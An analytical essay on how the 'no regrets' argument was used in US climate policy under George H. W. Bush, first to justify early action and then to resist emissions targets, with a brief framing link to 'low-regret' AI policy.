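# The "No Regrets" Argument in US Climate Policy, 1989–1997, and What It Implies for AI Policy

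## What a no-regrets measure is, and two ways of using the idea

In climate policy, a no-regrets measure cuts greenhouse-gas emissions and would be worth taking even if global warming turned out to be harmless. Better insulation is a typical example, because the fuel it saves can cover its cost. The idea became an established part of American climate policy under President George H. W. Bush, who held office from 1989 to 1993, and remained in use after he left. Officials first used it to argue for acting before the science was complete. Opponents of emissions limits later used it to argue against doing anything beyond no-regrets measures. Writers on artificial intelligence now recommend "low-regret" measures, and the phrase could be used in the same two ways.

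### The greenhouse question at the end of 1988

Carbon dioxide and several other gases trap heat, and burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air. Its concentration rose from about 315 parts per million in 1957 to about 350 in 1988, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a 1995 history by Hecht and Tirpak of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For most of those years the subject mainly concerned scientists and a few government offices. Then, in the summer of 1988, the Upper Midwest had its worst drought in fifty years, and on 23 June James Hansen, a climate modeller at NASA, told a Senate committee he was 99 per cent certain that the warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance. Many people concluded that greenhouse gases had caused the drought. Hansen had claimed only that a warmer world makes such events more likely, as the climatologist Stephen Schneider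 told a House subcommittee the following May (*Global Warming*). Accounts differ on what the 99 per cent referred to. Schneider applied it to the cause of the warming, while Discover's *Endless Summer* applies it to the rise in temperature itself.

The argument inside the government was already a few years old. The United Nations Environment Programme had urged Washington to act and wanted a climate treaty. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea, but most other agencies thought the evidence too weak to support policies that would probably be expensive. They could all accept a scientific assessment run by governments. Hecht and Tirpak report that some agencies backed it to "buy time", while others remembered that a similar assessment had prepared the ground for the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Two UN agencies founded the resulting body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate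 Change (IPCC), in 1988. The same year, a conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions. That call began a long dispute over "targets and timetables", meaning commitments to bring emissions to a stated level by a stated date. Bush, campaigning for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". When he took office in January 1989, the executive branch had not agreed on what to do.

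### The test

The clearest definition comes from a periodical called *Global Environmental Change Report*, which BuildingGreen, a publisher on sustainable construction, passed on to its readers. A measure is no-regrets if its benefits, such as lower energy bills, at least equal its cost to society when one leaves out every benefit that comes from limiting climate change. Write B for the benefits apart from climate and C for the cost, and the definition becomes:

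B ≥ C

An economist running an ordinary cost-benefit test would also count the climate. Write E for the expected climate benefit. To work it out, one takes each way the climate might turn out, multiplies its probability by the damage that the measure would avoid in that case, and adds up the products. A measure passes the ordinary test if:

B + E ≥ C

The two tests differ only in E. When E is positive, every measure that passes the first test also passes the second. Measures for which B < C ≤ B + E pass only the second. They have a net cost, but the damage they can be expected to prevent is worth at least that much. Nearly all of the political fight over no-regrets policy was about measures that their supporters placed in this group.

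E can be negative. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko held that warming would help farming and wildlife, and he called efforts to cut emissions a crime against humanity. On his view, the ordinary test is stricter than the no-regrets test, and a government could come to regret some of its no-regrets measures. Few people in the American debate went that far, but the name "no regrets" is accurate only if warming is harmless or harmful.

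Other definitions from the period are looser. Hecht and Tirpak describe the Bush policy as programmes "useful in their own right". *Climate Change*, a chapter of a Clinton White House report on the environment, defines no-regrets actions as those that save money or achieve other environmental goals while also reducing emissions. Neither definition includes the inequality, and a programme can be useful, or clean the air a little, and still cost more than it is worth. The wording also affects which benefits go into B. Fairly few measures qualify if B is only the money saved on energy. More qualify if B also counts the illness avoided when a power station burns less coal, and some of these cost a company money but leave society better off. Economists dispute how many such measures exist. A 1991 National Academy of Sciences panel, cited by the Congressional Research Service, thought the United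 States could cut or offset 10 to 40 per cent of its emissions at low cost or some net saving, whereas Bush's economic advisers expected cleaner energy to cost at least $800 billion by 2100.

The definition also doesn't specify how far to take a measure. Each extra layer of insulation saves less fuel than the one before. A builder who ignores the climate stops at the layer whose fuel savings just cover its price, while one who counts the climate adds a few more. The thicker insulation may still satisfy B ≥ C as a whole, because the surplus savings from the early layers can cover the shortfall on the later ones. So two people can both favour "no-regrets insulation" and disagree about how much to install.

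### The least that should be done, or the most

The definition determines which measures count as no-regrets, but not what a government should do about the rest. A government can add either of two quite different rules to cover them.

On the floor reading, no-regrets measures are the least a government should do now. It adopts them without waiting for the science, because they are worth adopting whatever scientists find. It then judges every other measure on its merits, by the ordinary test or something like it.

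On the ceiling reading, a government should adopt no-regrets measures and reject all others until somebody proves the danger.

In conversation the two can be hard to tell apart, since a supporter of either will say "let us do the things that make sense anyway". The algebra separates them. Put a weight w on the climate term:

B + wE ≥ C

This is the ordinary test when w = 1 and the ceiling rule when w = 0. The ceiling rule therefore gives avoided climate damage no weight in choosing measures, even though fear of that damage prompted the discussion. As a result, the list of approved measures does not respond to evidence about the danger. If new research showed that a severe outcome was ten times more likely than previously thought, E would rise roughly tenfold, but the ceiling rule would approve no additional measures. The condition "until somebody proves the danger" is supposed to fix this,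 but it keeps the weight at zero while the probability climbs, then raises it to one when the proof arrives. When that happens depends on who decides what counts as proof.

A defender of the ceiling might leave E out because it is too speculative to quantify. This has the same effect on the choice as estimating E at zero, and few climate scientists of the time would have given that estimate. Schneider told Congress in 1989 that the chance of rapid and possibly catastrophic change was almost certainly "in the first decimal place", meaning at least one in ten. He thought a warming of several degrees Celsius within fifty years more likely than not. One can dispute his figures, and he labelled his policy views as personal value judgements, but he added that waiting for more evidence is a value judgement too. The better defence of the ceiling is that governments are bad at choosing costly measures,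 or that the measures on offer would prevent very little damage. Those are claims about C and the size of E, so anyone who makes them is already using the ordinary test.

In decision theory, "regret" is the gap between the result a person got and the best result they could have had by knowing how things would turn out. The "no regrets" slogan covers only the case in which warming proves harmless. If warming proves severe, a government that took only no-regrets measures may have a great deal to regret.

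Both readings had adherents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IPCC's early advice called for actions "justifiable in their own right" and also for actions that governments could modify as their understanding of the climate grew, which leaves room to do more. The Clinton White House listed among the findings of the IPCC's 1995 assessment that there was good reason to go beyond a no-regrets strategy. A BuildingGreen article reported the same finding and treated the cheap measures as a first step on which sceptics and believers could agree. The ceiling reading appears in *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets*, published in 2000 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. *Greenhouse Policy Without Regrets* rejected costly regulation as poor insurance against climate change. The no-regrets policy it proposed, in place of emissions limits, was to repeal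 government interventions that stood in the way of cleaner technology.

### Neighbouring arguments

The precautionary principle is one of three other positions on climate uncertainty that often come up in the same debates. It holds that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action, and the 1992 climate treaty includes a version of it. The principle can support measures with a net cost, but it depends on there being a threat, whereas a no-regrets measure would be worth taking even without one.

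The insurance argument, which Schneider made in his 1989 testimony, supports paying something now to reduce the chance or size of a large later loss. A no-regrets measure is not insurance in this sense because it has no net cost.

The wait-and-see argument is for postponing costly action until research narrows the uncertainty. The Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank with readers in the White House, argued in a report that computer models were too inaccurate to warrant any policy response and that three to five years of well-funded modelling would provide the answers. Academic and government scientists attacked the report as unreviewed and far too optimistic, and Schneider doubted that reliable regional forecasts would be available in less than about twenty years.

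Taken strictly, wait-and-see is a reason to do nothing yet. Treating no-regrets measures as a ceiling makes waiting easier to defend in public, since a government can take the free measures and still wait on all the others.

### Where the phrase came from

The idea predates the phrase "no regrets." In April 1979 the American Association for the Advancement of Science held a workshop in Annapolis, Maryland, for the Department of Energy, on how warming caused by carbon dioxide might affect nature and society. The workshop's report, *Carbon Dioxide Effects Research and Assessment Program*, contains a text by a panel that included the sociologist Elise Boulding. The "tie-in" strategy that Schneider later promoted comes from that text. It ties the response to climate change to other goals that people already share, so that the effort is worthwhile even if the predicted warming does not come.

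Gus Speth (1981) made a similar case in *Carbon Dioxide Buildup*, a speech at the University of Minnesota. Speth had chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House's environmental office, under President Carter. He called for limited steps, above all greater energy efficiency and more solar and other renewable power, and remarked that they were reasonable quite apart from carbon dioxide. He was clear that they were only a beginning. He rejected the idea that the country could safely wait a decade before deciding, and he wanted opponents of these modest steps to carry the burden of argument. He also suggested an international goal of holding carbon dioxide to not much more than 50 per cent above its pre-industrial level. He calculated that if fossil-fuel use kept growing at 2.5 per cent a year through the 1980s, meeting that goal would require worldwide use to peak in the first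 decade of the twenty-first century, at about a third above its 1981 level. Free measures alone could not have achieved that.

Who first said "no regrets" about the climate is uncertain. The history blog All Our Yesterdays, in *Je ne fais rein pour regretter… #climate jargon*, traces the phrase to a speech by Bush's secretary of state, James Baker, on 30 January 1989, but quotes no line containing it. Hecht and Tirpak quote a different phrase from the speech, "prudent steps that are already justified on grounds other than climate change". They date the speech to February, which must be a mistake, because the *Washington Post* reported it on 31 January, according to the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo, a book on climate denial. Baker certainly voiced the idea, but he may not have used the slogan. By July 1991 the phrase was in the title of an article in the journal *Foreign Policy*, *A "No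 Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin 1991). In it, C. Boyden Gray, the White House counsel, and David Rivkin explained the administration's approach to international environmental agreements.

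## 1989–1990: From a reason to act early to a reason to refuse targets

Baker spoke at the State Department on 30 January 1989, ten days after Bush's inauguration. He addressed the IPCC's Response Strategies Working Group, which the United States chaired and which was to draw up options for governments. Delegates from more than 40 countries attended. The Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel* reported that no senior official of the new administration had yet spoken about the global environment.

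Baker made four points in the speech. First, the world probably could not wait for scientists to resolve every uncertainty. Second, governments should in the meantime "focus immediately" on prudent steps that they could already justify on other grounds, namely cutting emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer and also trap heat), using energy more efficiently, and replanting forests. Third, any global solution should be as specific and cost-effective as possible. Fourth, it should reconcile economic development with a safe environment. State Department officials later summarised these points in draft answers to questions from Senator Joseph Biden, which Frederick Bernthal, the assistant secretary for environment and science, circulated on 9 February (Bernthal (1989), in *Attached Background Material*).

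In this form the idea is an argument against delay. Baker presented his three steps as things governments could do while the research went on, and he did not say they should stop there. That is close to the floor reading. But he gave no rule for judging costlier measures, and his conditions about cost-effectiveness and development made them easy to reject.

Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, thought the three steps would fall short. He said better energy efficiency was critically important but would not be enough. Fossil fuels supplied 80 to 85 per cent of the world's energy, and forecasters expected industrialised countries to burn 15 per cent more of them by 2000 and developing countries' use to grow faster. Efficiency gains would have to cancel that growth before emissions fell at all, and limiting warming would take "substantial reductions". Governments would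 therefore face harder decisions about replacing fossil fuels.

American officials also disagreed among themselves. Representatives of several US agencies proposed conflicting approaches in a closed part of the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times. Rafe Pomerance of the World Resources Institute, an environmental policy group, welcomed the speech but said the issue was whether there would be "leadership that makes decisions".

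### The State Department memos of February 1989

Later readers of the State Department's papers most often quote the line "We simply cannot wait". Wampler (2015), in *U.S. Climate Change Policy in the 1980s*, an introduction to the declassified memos for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, took it as a warning that research must not become an excuse for delay. That is fair, but the sentence before it shows that officials meant the country could not wait to "begin to weigh impacts and possible responses", which they said prudence required.

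Another draft answer in the bundle addressed whether the United States should endorse the Toronto conference's call for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. Officials proposed replying that governments first needed a better understanding of the costs and benefits, as well as an international commitment to act. The United States should lead, they suggested, by analysing the problem and by limiting greenhouse gases "if scientific evidence demands we do so". They still called Bush the president-elect, so they must have written the answer before his inauguration on 20 January, ahead of Baker's speech. The administration's reluctance to accept targets therefore goes back as far as its enthusiasm for early steps.

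Some of the department's staff wanted to go further. *Environmental Issues*, a State Department paper of 15 February, called climate change the most far-reaching environmental issue of the time. Officials told Baker that the country could not develop a credible international strategy unless it addressed its own carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels. They expected the government to work out a domestic plan for "stabilizing and then reducing" fossil-fuel use, and to base its diplomacy on that plan.

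Twelve days later Bernthal sent Baker a revised review that dropped the plan to reduce fossil-fuel use. *Review of Key Foreign Policy Issues* (Bernthal, 1989) instead included an estimate that replacing the country's coal-fired electricity alone could cost half a trillion dollars. Bernthal added that uncertainties about clouds and oceans made such costs hard to justify politically. However, he described a number of prudent measures as ones "that we would never regret whether or not global warming ever occurs". His examples were energy efficiency, reforestation and phasing out CFCs, the same three steps as Baker's. He also recommended short-term incentives to burn natural gas and the development of simpler and safer nuclear reactors.

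Bernthal's version uses the word "regret", which does not appear in the accounts of Baker's speech, and it contrasts the cheap measures with a large cost that the government would rather not pay. It already contains most of the later argument for the ceiling, but Bernthal did not conclude that the cheap measures were enough. He said the government must begin to consider "rational response strategies" while the research continued. It is unclear why the stronger passage disappeared, though one of the several other department offices that cleared the revised paper may have objected.

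### May 1989: Hansen's testimony and the decision to back a treaty

John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, was the main opponent of a stronger policy inside the White House. He had an engineering degree and strong views on the science. He told the journalist William Stevens that he saw the drive to limit carbon dioxide as the latest cause of people who opposed economic growth. David Lipsky quotes Stevens in the notes to The Parrot and the Igloo, along with Nathaniel Rich's account of how Sununu went to Baker after the January speech and told him to leave the science to the scientists. William Reilly, the head of the EPA, disagreed with Sununu and wanted the United States to lead the negotiations.

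The quarrel became public on 8 May, when James Hansen testified before a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore. Gore asked why Hansen's written testimony contradicted itself. In one paragraph Hansen stated that better computer models were very unlikely to overturn the conclusion that greenhouse gases would intensify drought in most low and middle latitudes. In the next he appeared to call that conclusion unreliable. Hansen replied that he had not written the second paragraph (transcript in Hansen 1989, in *Climate Surprises*). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that reviews officials' testimony, had added it in the first person over his objection. OMB had also inserted the claim that the relative contribution of nature and human activity to the growth of greenhouse gases was unknown. Hansen had managed only to get an exception for CFCs, because they have no natural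 source.

Gore connected the edit to the talks in Geneva, where the IPCC working group's steering committee was meeting. He said the administration was telling other governments that no action was justified without more study, while concealing from Congress what the studies showed. Hansen reminded Gore to distinguish truth from opinion, and said he had no objection to officials reviewing statements of policy. Marlin Fitzwater, the president's spokesman, defended the changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disputes Hinder Action on World Warming Trend*, he said that OMB had only wanted to make clear that not all scientists agreed with Hansen and that the administration had not yet decided which view to accept.

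Four days after the hearing, Bush announced that he expected the Geneva process to lead to "formal negotiations" on a framework convention (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989). A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and procedures and leaves specific obligations to later agreements. He also promised an international workshop in the autumn. The Los Angeles Times editorial *A Welcome Reversal of Policy* contrasted the announcement with the go-slow approach that Sununu had urged until a few days earlier, against the wishes of the EPA and the State Department.

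Bush's statement was a reversal on whether to hold talks, but it contained no target, and he wanted the process to reach "international scientific consensus on the seriousness of the issue". The kind of treaty the administration had in mind became clearer in August, when William Nitze, Bernthal's deputy for the environment, prepared a memorandum on its possible elements, which the National Security Archive (2026) has summarised. His model was the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which countries promised to cooperate and left the contentious provisions for later. According to the memorandum, the objective was to protect social, environmental and economic well-being from the effects of climate change, not to protect the climate "per se". That wording allows the cost of cutting emissions to be weighed against the damage from not cutting them, which is reasonable, but it also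 means that a rise in temperature alone would not oblige anyone to act.

The Vienna model left room for targets. Two years after Vienna, governments agreed in Montreal to halve their production of CFCs. A supporter of strong action could therefore accept Nitze's design as a first stage that targets could follow, just as they could accept Baker's three steps.

### Noordwijk and Malta

Environment ministers were due to meet at Noordwijk in the Netherlands in early November, and Reilly planned to use his speech there to call for a session to begin writing the treaty. In late October Sununu and Allan Bromley, the president's science adviser and a nuclear physicist from Yale, forced him to drop the idea, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *In Policy Shift, U.S. Seeks Talks on Global Warming*. They argued that the evidence, especially on how warming would affect people, was too thin to begin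 a treaty that could cost American industry billions of dollars. They also feared that a host government would be pressed to accept unrealistic steps. Reilly replied that the country risked looking like a laggard. The Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee, had discussed climate change that month. The files of C. Boyden Gray, who explained the no-regrets doctrine in print in 1991, list a meeting on 20 October and are held at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library.

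Bromley then travelled to Noordwijk with Reilly, and environmental groups publicly accused the White House of sending Bromley as a watchdog. Many other delegations wanted a declaration calling for countries to stabilise their greenhouse-gas emissions by the end of the century. The United States and Japan weakened it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Politics, Science Shift Bush Stand on Global Warming*, and members of both parties in Congress criticised the administration for doing so.

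The White House (1989) presented the outcome as an agreement. In its statement of 7 November, it said that industrialised countries should stabilise carbon dioxide "as soon as possible" and that it was "timely to investigate quantitative targets". The statement no longer included a date, but it kept the idea of a target. The White House also listed measures the country was already taking, including clean-air legislation, stricter fuel-efficiency standards for cars, energy conservation and reforestation. It said that through these measures the United States was "already playing a leading role" in reducing carbon dioxide emissions.

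In January, Baker had recommended such steps to governments that might otherwise wait. The White House now cited the list to governments that wanted a commitment with a date, as evidence that the United States was doing its part without such a commitment.

At his meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev off Malta on 2 December, Bush shifted again on talks, offering to host the first negotiating session for a treaty the following autumn. Bromley said the call for negotiations had been premature a month earlier but no longer was, because "we know a lot more now than we knew even a few months ago". Other officials told the Los Angeles Times that the change was also made because the United States looked as if it was dragging its feet. One said the administration should be "perceived as leading", and he too pointed to the fuel-economy standards and the clean-air bill. Scientists are unlikely to have learned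 enough in a month to justify the change, so the diplomatic explanation is more convincing, though both may have played a part. Bush had again agreed to negotiate without agreeing to limit emissions.

### Bush's speeches of February and April 1990

On 5 February 1990 Bush became the first American president to address the IPCC. Baker had said a year earlier that the world could probably not afford to wait. Bush listed steps the country had taken "even as we wait for the benefits of this research" and said they "make sense on their own merits" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library 1990): research into efficient technology, a revised Clean Air Act, a plan to plant a billion trees a year on private land, and a review of national energy strategy. He quoted Baker once, on the need for specific and cost-effective solutions, but left out Baker's warning about delay. He announced an increase of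 nearly 60 per cent in funds for climate research but offered no target.

The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Ties Action on Environment to Economics* called the delegates' response "strikingly modest". Some European governments had already set dates for freezing their carbon dioxide emissions. The Dutch had chosen 2000 and were considering the mid-1990s, and a Dutch environmentalist worried that others would not follow unless the largest emitter also acted. Daniel Becker of the Sierra Club, a US environmental group, complained that Bush had talked more about economics than about the environment. The only thing Stewart Boyle, a British campaigner, could say in the speech's favour was that Bush had turned up.

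On 17 and 18 April, Bush held the White House conference on the science and economics of climate change that he had promised at Malta. In his opening speech, *Remarks at the Opening Session of the White House Conference* (1990), he described two scientists who had argued on television the previous Sunday. One warned that the Earth could be nine degrees Fahrenheit warmer by the end of the next century. The other saw no evidence of rapid change and feared that the country would impoverish itself for "a warming that never comes". Bush responded that "what we need are facts". He gave the two men equal weight and did not say how many other scientists agreed with each. He also did not ask what a government should do while respected experts disagree, which is the question the insurance argument addresses.

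Several delegations objected. West Germany's environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, said that "gaps in knowledge" must not become an excuse for worldwide inaction, and asked for a debate on measures to curb emissions (Los Angeles Times (1990)). The press coverage that Lipsky collected for *The Parrot and the Igloo* suggests that the administration heavily stage-managed the event. The *Chicago Tribune* reported that only administration officials spoke in the two public sessions. Environmentalists found a two-page list of talking points and "debates to avoid" left on a podium. *Nature* reported that when Sununu heard the European Communities planned a critical press conference, he sent word that it could seriously damage future negotiations.

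By the closing session Bush had to answer the charge that he was using research to put off action. He said the debate was not about research versus action, because the United States was "already taking action to stabilize and reduce emissions". He added in *Remarks at the Closing Session of the White House Conference* (Bush, 1990) that the phase-out of CFCs, the Clean Air Act, tree planting and other policies would cut greenhouse-gas emissions by 15 per cent in ten years. He acknowledged that the government had developed these policies "to address a broad range of environmental concerns", so it would have wanted them anyway. He also encouraged a framework convention, but only "if a decision is made that environmental action is needed to reduce net emissions".

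The phase-out of CFCs, which the government had adopted to protect the ozone layer, could account for Bush's entire 15 per cent reduction. The figure sounds like the kind of cut that the Europeans wanted, but the Noordwijk dispute had been about carbon dioxide. In November the White House had put CFCs at about a quarter of American greenhouse emissions and had said that the country would stop using them by 2000. If total emissions were 100 units, 25 of them CFCs, eliminating CFCs would leave 75. For the total to fall only to 85, the other gases together, with carbon dioxide the largest, would have to rise by about 13 per cent. This calculation assumes that both statements counted the gases in the same way, and Bush did not explain his method. If he meant a cut against a business-as-usual projection (a forecast of emissions without new policy), the phase-out could still account for the whole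 reduction, but his figure does not show whether emissions would fall at all.

Counting all the gases together was reasonable in itself, since CFCs do trap heat and an agreement that covers every gas lets a country begin with the cheapest reductions. Bush called for a "comprehensive approach" that would cover both the sources of greenhouse gases and the "sinks", such as forests, that absorb them. In 1990, however, the method also conveniently allowed a measure already under way to substitute for a limit on burning coal and oil.

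### When "start with these" became "these instead of targets"

April 1990 is the best single date for this shift. By then Bush had put together all the parts of the later position. He cited measures that the country wanted for other reasons as proof that it was acting, gave a figure for their combined effect, and made any further commitment depend on a decision that warming required one. There is a fair case for November 1989, because the Noordwijk statement contains the first part, but the administration still accepted then that targets were worth investigating.

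The White House certainly accepted no target for carbon dioxide in these two years, and from November 1989 it answered calls for one by pointing to existing measures. It is much less certain from the documents that anyone ever decided to treat measures that made sense on their own merits as a limit rather than a starting point. Bush did not say in either April speech that the country should do nothing beyond them. That limit has to be inferred from the way he used the list of existing measures, and an official of the time could have replied that Bush was only waiting for the IPCC's first report, due later in 1990.

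That defence weakened as the year went on. The IPCC's scientists reported in May that holding long-lived gases such as carbon dioxide at their 1990 concentrations would require immediate emissions cuts of more than 60 per cent. In the autumn, after Bush's clean-air bill had passed, officials in Washington were still saying that they knew too little about the greenhouse effect to justify capping carbon dioxide, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Too Cool on Warming*. The administration published its strategy in February 1991, and Gray and Rivkin set out the doctrine behind it that summer.

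The change was also limited. Reluctance about targets predated Bush's presidency, and Bernthal had compared cheap measures with an "immense" cost by the end of February. Between then and April 1990, the administration dropped the urgency. Baker's warning about waiting had made the other steps a beginning, and without it the same list could serve as a complete policy.

### Was it Sununu?

Many accounts of the period blame Sununu, and the evidence for that is substantial. He blocked Reilly in October 1989. Michael Weisskopf of the *Washington Post*, in a 1992 article that Lipsky quotes in *The Parrot and the Igloo*, reported that Sununu also tore up and rewrote the February 1990 speech after Baker, Reilly and the energy secretary, James Watkins, had approved a draft. Baker then withdrew from the issue. Weisskopf also held Sununu responsible for Nitze's dismissal. A State Department colleague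 recalled that the final provocation was Nitze's suggestion of a European-style petrol tax, a kind of measure that Baker's three steps did not include.

Sununu acknowledged to reporters that he had made some changes to the speech, but only to make it "reflective" of administration policy (Los Angeles Times' *Bush Cautions Against Global Warming Steps That Burden Industry*). This explanation was self-serving but not obviously false. The policy in February 1990 was to accept no targets, and an approved draft that promised specific steps might have gone beyond it.

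Several facts do not fit the account that blames Sununu alone. Bromley sided with him in October, and OMB, under its director Richard Darman, altered Hansen's testimony. Sununu opposed backing treaty talks in May 1989 and again in the autumn, and Bush overrode him both times within weeks. Bush could presumably have overridden him on targets too, but he never did. Officials had also drafted the case against endorsing the Toronto target before Sununu started work at the White House.

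Bush's own opinion is harder to establish. Weisskopf's article had the headline "Bush Was Aloof in Warming Debate", and aloofness would explain why so much depended on whoever controlled the final draft. E&E News' 2018 retrospective, *This is when the GOP turned away from climate policy*, concluded that Bush ignored Washington's sceptical think tanks on acid rain but "acquiesced" to them on climate change, which suggests he went along with them without necessarily agreeing. But he pushed a costly clean-air law through Congress to address acid rain while Sununu was his chief of staff, which counts against the view that he was captive to his staff. Wampler gives more weight to growing business opposition, which would have put pressure on any chief of staff.

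The strongest evidence is that the climate treaty Bush signed in June 1992 still contained no binding target, even though Sununu had resigned the previous December, partly over his use of government aircraft and cars. Sununu probably made the administration's tone harsher, its speeches more sceptical and its internal debate shorter. Without him, Baker's warning might have carried over into the February speech, but the administration would not have committed to cutting carbon dioxide by a fixed date unless Bush wanted to.

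## 1991: The argument for stopping at no-regrets measures

By early 1991 the Bush administration had a list of climate measures but no carbon dioxide target, and it had to explain to other governments why the list was enough. On 4 February, delegates from 89 countries met at Chantilly, Virginia, to begin negotiating a climate treaty. The White House gave them a brochure, *America's Climate Change Strategy*, which described a programme of energy efficiency, cleaner air, new technology and tree planting. Michael DeLand, chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality, told them that by the turn of the century the United States would hold its greenhouse-gas emissions at their 1987 level, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Eases Position on Global Warming* (1991).

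DeLand's figure was a forecast of what officials expected the measures to achieve, though it sounded like a target. The United States was not offering to be bound by it. Like Bush's 15 per cent the year before, it counted the phase-out of CFCs. Critics suspected that the attention to gases already covered by other agreements was meant to draw the debate away from carbon dioxide.

That summer, Gray and Rivkin published the policy's best-known defence in *Foreign Policy*. Gray was not one of the administration's hardliners on the environment. MasterResource (2018), a free-market blog that opposes climate regulation, groups him with William Reilly of the EPA among the advisers who found environmental causes attractive. So the no-regrets doctrine was not only a cover for indifference.

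Hecht and Tirpak boil the American position down to three principles: no-regrets programmes, the comprehensive approach to greenhouse gases, and voluntary action without binding targets. The reasoning behind the position, pieced together from what officials said and the studies they used, runs like this:

1. Nobody knows how much the climate will warm or how much harm that will do.
2. Research will narrow the uncertainty fairly soon.
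3. Waiting for the results costs little.
4. Binding cuts made now would cost a great deal.
5. Measures that pay for themselves give useful protection in the meantime.

The United States should therefore take the measures that pay for themselves and accept no binding targets.

Someone can fully accept that greenhouse gases warm the planet and still make this argument. But it depends on all five premises, and the evidence for them was uneven.

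### How uncertain the warming was

The IPCC's scientists estimated in 1990 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. Some Americans thought even the bottom of that range was too high. At a closed meeting at Harvard in March 1991, a participant reported that a National Research Council committee had asked believers and sceptics for their personal best guesses. These ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 degrees, with the ocean delaying the warming by 50 to 250 years. *Negotiating a Global Climate Change Agreement* (1991), the Belfer Center's unattributed record of the meeting, also reports that several participants were troubled because the IPCC seemed to presume the largest and fastest changes. The delay mattered to them because cutting emissions quickly costs far more than cutting them slowly.

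John Sununu argued from uncertainty more bluntly. In early 1992, in his last weeks at the White House, he attended a one-day meeting of scientists and economists organised by the chemist John Deutch. According to the transcript, MIT's *Workshop on Global Climate Change*, he complained of a "rush to judgment" on what he considered a trillion-dollar decision. He cited two scares that, in his view, governments had rightly ignored. One was a prediction that a comet would cool the globe, and the other was the Club of Rome's warnings in the 1970s that economic growth was heading for collapse.

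He also asked whether natural flows of carbon into the air were much larger than the human share. Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund agreed that they were, at about 200 billion tons a year in each direction. But he said ice cores showed that those flows had balanced for 10,000 years, so an extra 7 or 8 billion tons from human activity made a big difference. The geophysicist Gordon MacDonald said that once he included deforestation, nobody could identify where about 2.2 billion tons of carbon a year were going. This gap in the accounts gave no reason to doubt that carbon dioxide was building up in the air, because instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii had measured the rise since the 1950s.

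The objection to this premise is that uncertainty does not favour inaction. Suppose, for illustration, that damage grows with the square of the warming. A certain warming of 2 degrees then does 4 units of damage. An even chance of 1 degree or 3 degrees does 5 units on average (either 1 or 9), although the average warming is the same. If large warmings do disproportionate harm, a wider range of possible outcomes makes protection worth more.

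A defender could answer that the square was an assumption, and that nobody in 1991 had good figures for the damage at any level of warming. *Economics, ethics, and climate policy* similarly argues that gross uncertainty limits what cost-benefit analysis can do. But it considers sustainable development as an alternative standard, which concerns what people now alive owe to later generations. Doubts about the figures do not justify leaving avoided damage out altogether.

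### How soon research would settle the matter

Sununu told the MIT meeting that the administration was spending well over a billion dollars a year to clarify the science, which he thought reasonable for a trillion-dollar decision. His view holds up arithmetically, because a billion dollars spent on a year's research pays for itself if it raises the chance of avoiding a trillion-dollar mistake by a tenth of a percentage point.

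This is a good reason to pay for research, but it justifies postponing everything else only if the answers will come soon. The Marshall Institute had promised them in three to five years, while Schneider doubted that reliable regional forecasts would arrive in under twenty. MacDonald's presentation at MIT supported the longer estimate. He removed the upward trend from the past century's temperature record and found that about 60 per cent of the remaining variation came from swings lasting more than ten years. He attributed them to slow movements in the ocean, which scientists understood poorly. Five more years of temperature readings would show little of a twenty-year swing, so a quick answer would have had to come from better ocean models.

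The IPCC estimated in 1990 that doubling carbon dioxide would cause 1.5 to 4.5 degrees of warming. It gave the same range in 1995 and again in 2013, and did not narrow the likely range substantially until 2021, when it gave 2.5 to 4 degrees. Policymakers who waited for a narrower range before acting would have waited thirty years.

Research did answer a different question quickly. In 1995, about four years after the Bush administration published its strategy, the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the global climate, a finding that the Clinton White House repeated in its own report on the environment. The Marshall Institute's timetable was therefore plausible for some kinds of result. But the Bush administration had not said which result would change its policy. Sununu cited the ozone layer as proof that it would act once the data were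 clear, but in the same remarks he did not describe what clear data about the climate would look like.

### What waiting costs

The claim that delay is cheap was the most technical part of the argument, and economists and climate scientists gave it support in the years after 1991. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, so the climate responds to total emissions over many decades and very little to any single year's. Cutting emissions later can in principle lead to the same concentration as cutting them now. Waiting also lets a country use its old power stations until they wear out, and gives cheaper replacements time to arrive.

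James Hammitt, Robert Lempert and Michael Schlesinger tested the idea in *Nature* in 1992, in *A Sequential-Decision Strategy for Abating Climate Change*. They compared two ways of spending the years from 1992 to 2002. In the moderate policy, governments only conserve energy. In the aggressive one they conserve energy and also begin switching away from fossil fuels. In both cases governments then spend the following decades on the cheapest path that keeps warming under a chosen limit. Which start turned out cheaper depended on that limit and on how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide:

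| Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | The moderate start is cheaper if the limit is above |
|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 2.9°C |
| 2.5°C | 2.1°C |
| 1.5°C | 1.5°C |
| 0.5°C | 0.9°C |

If doubling carbon dioxide warms the planet by 2.5 degrees and governments want to stay below 3, they lose nothing by starting with conservation alone. If they want to stay below 2, they should start switching fuels at once. No formal model gave the administration's position better support, since starting with conservation alone closely resembles a no-regrets programme. But the study's plan also sets a limit on warming and requires whatever later cuts are needed to meet it. Hammitt and his co-authors showed that no-regrets measures could be a sensible beginning, but a government that stopped there would be following only the cheaper half of their plan.

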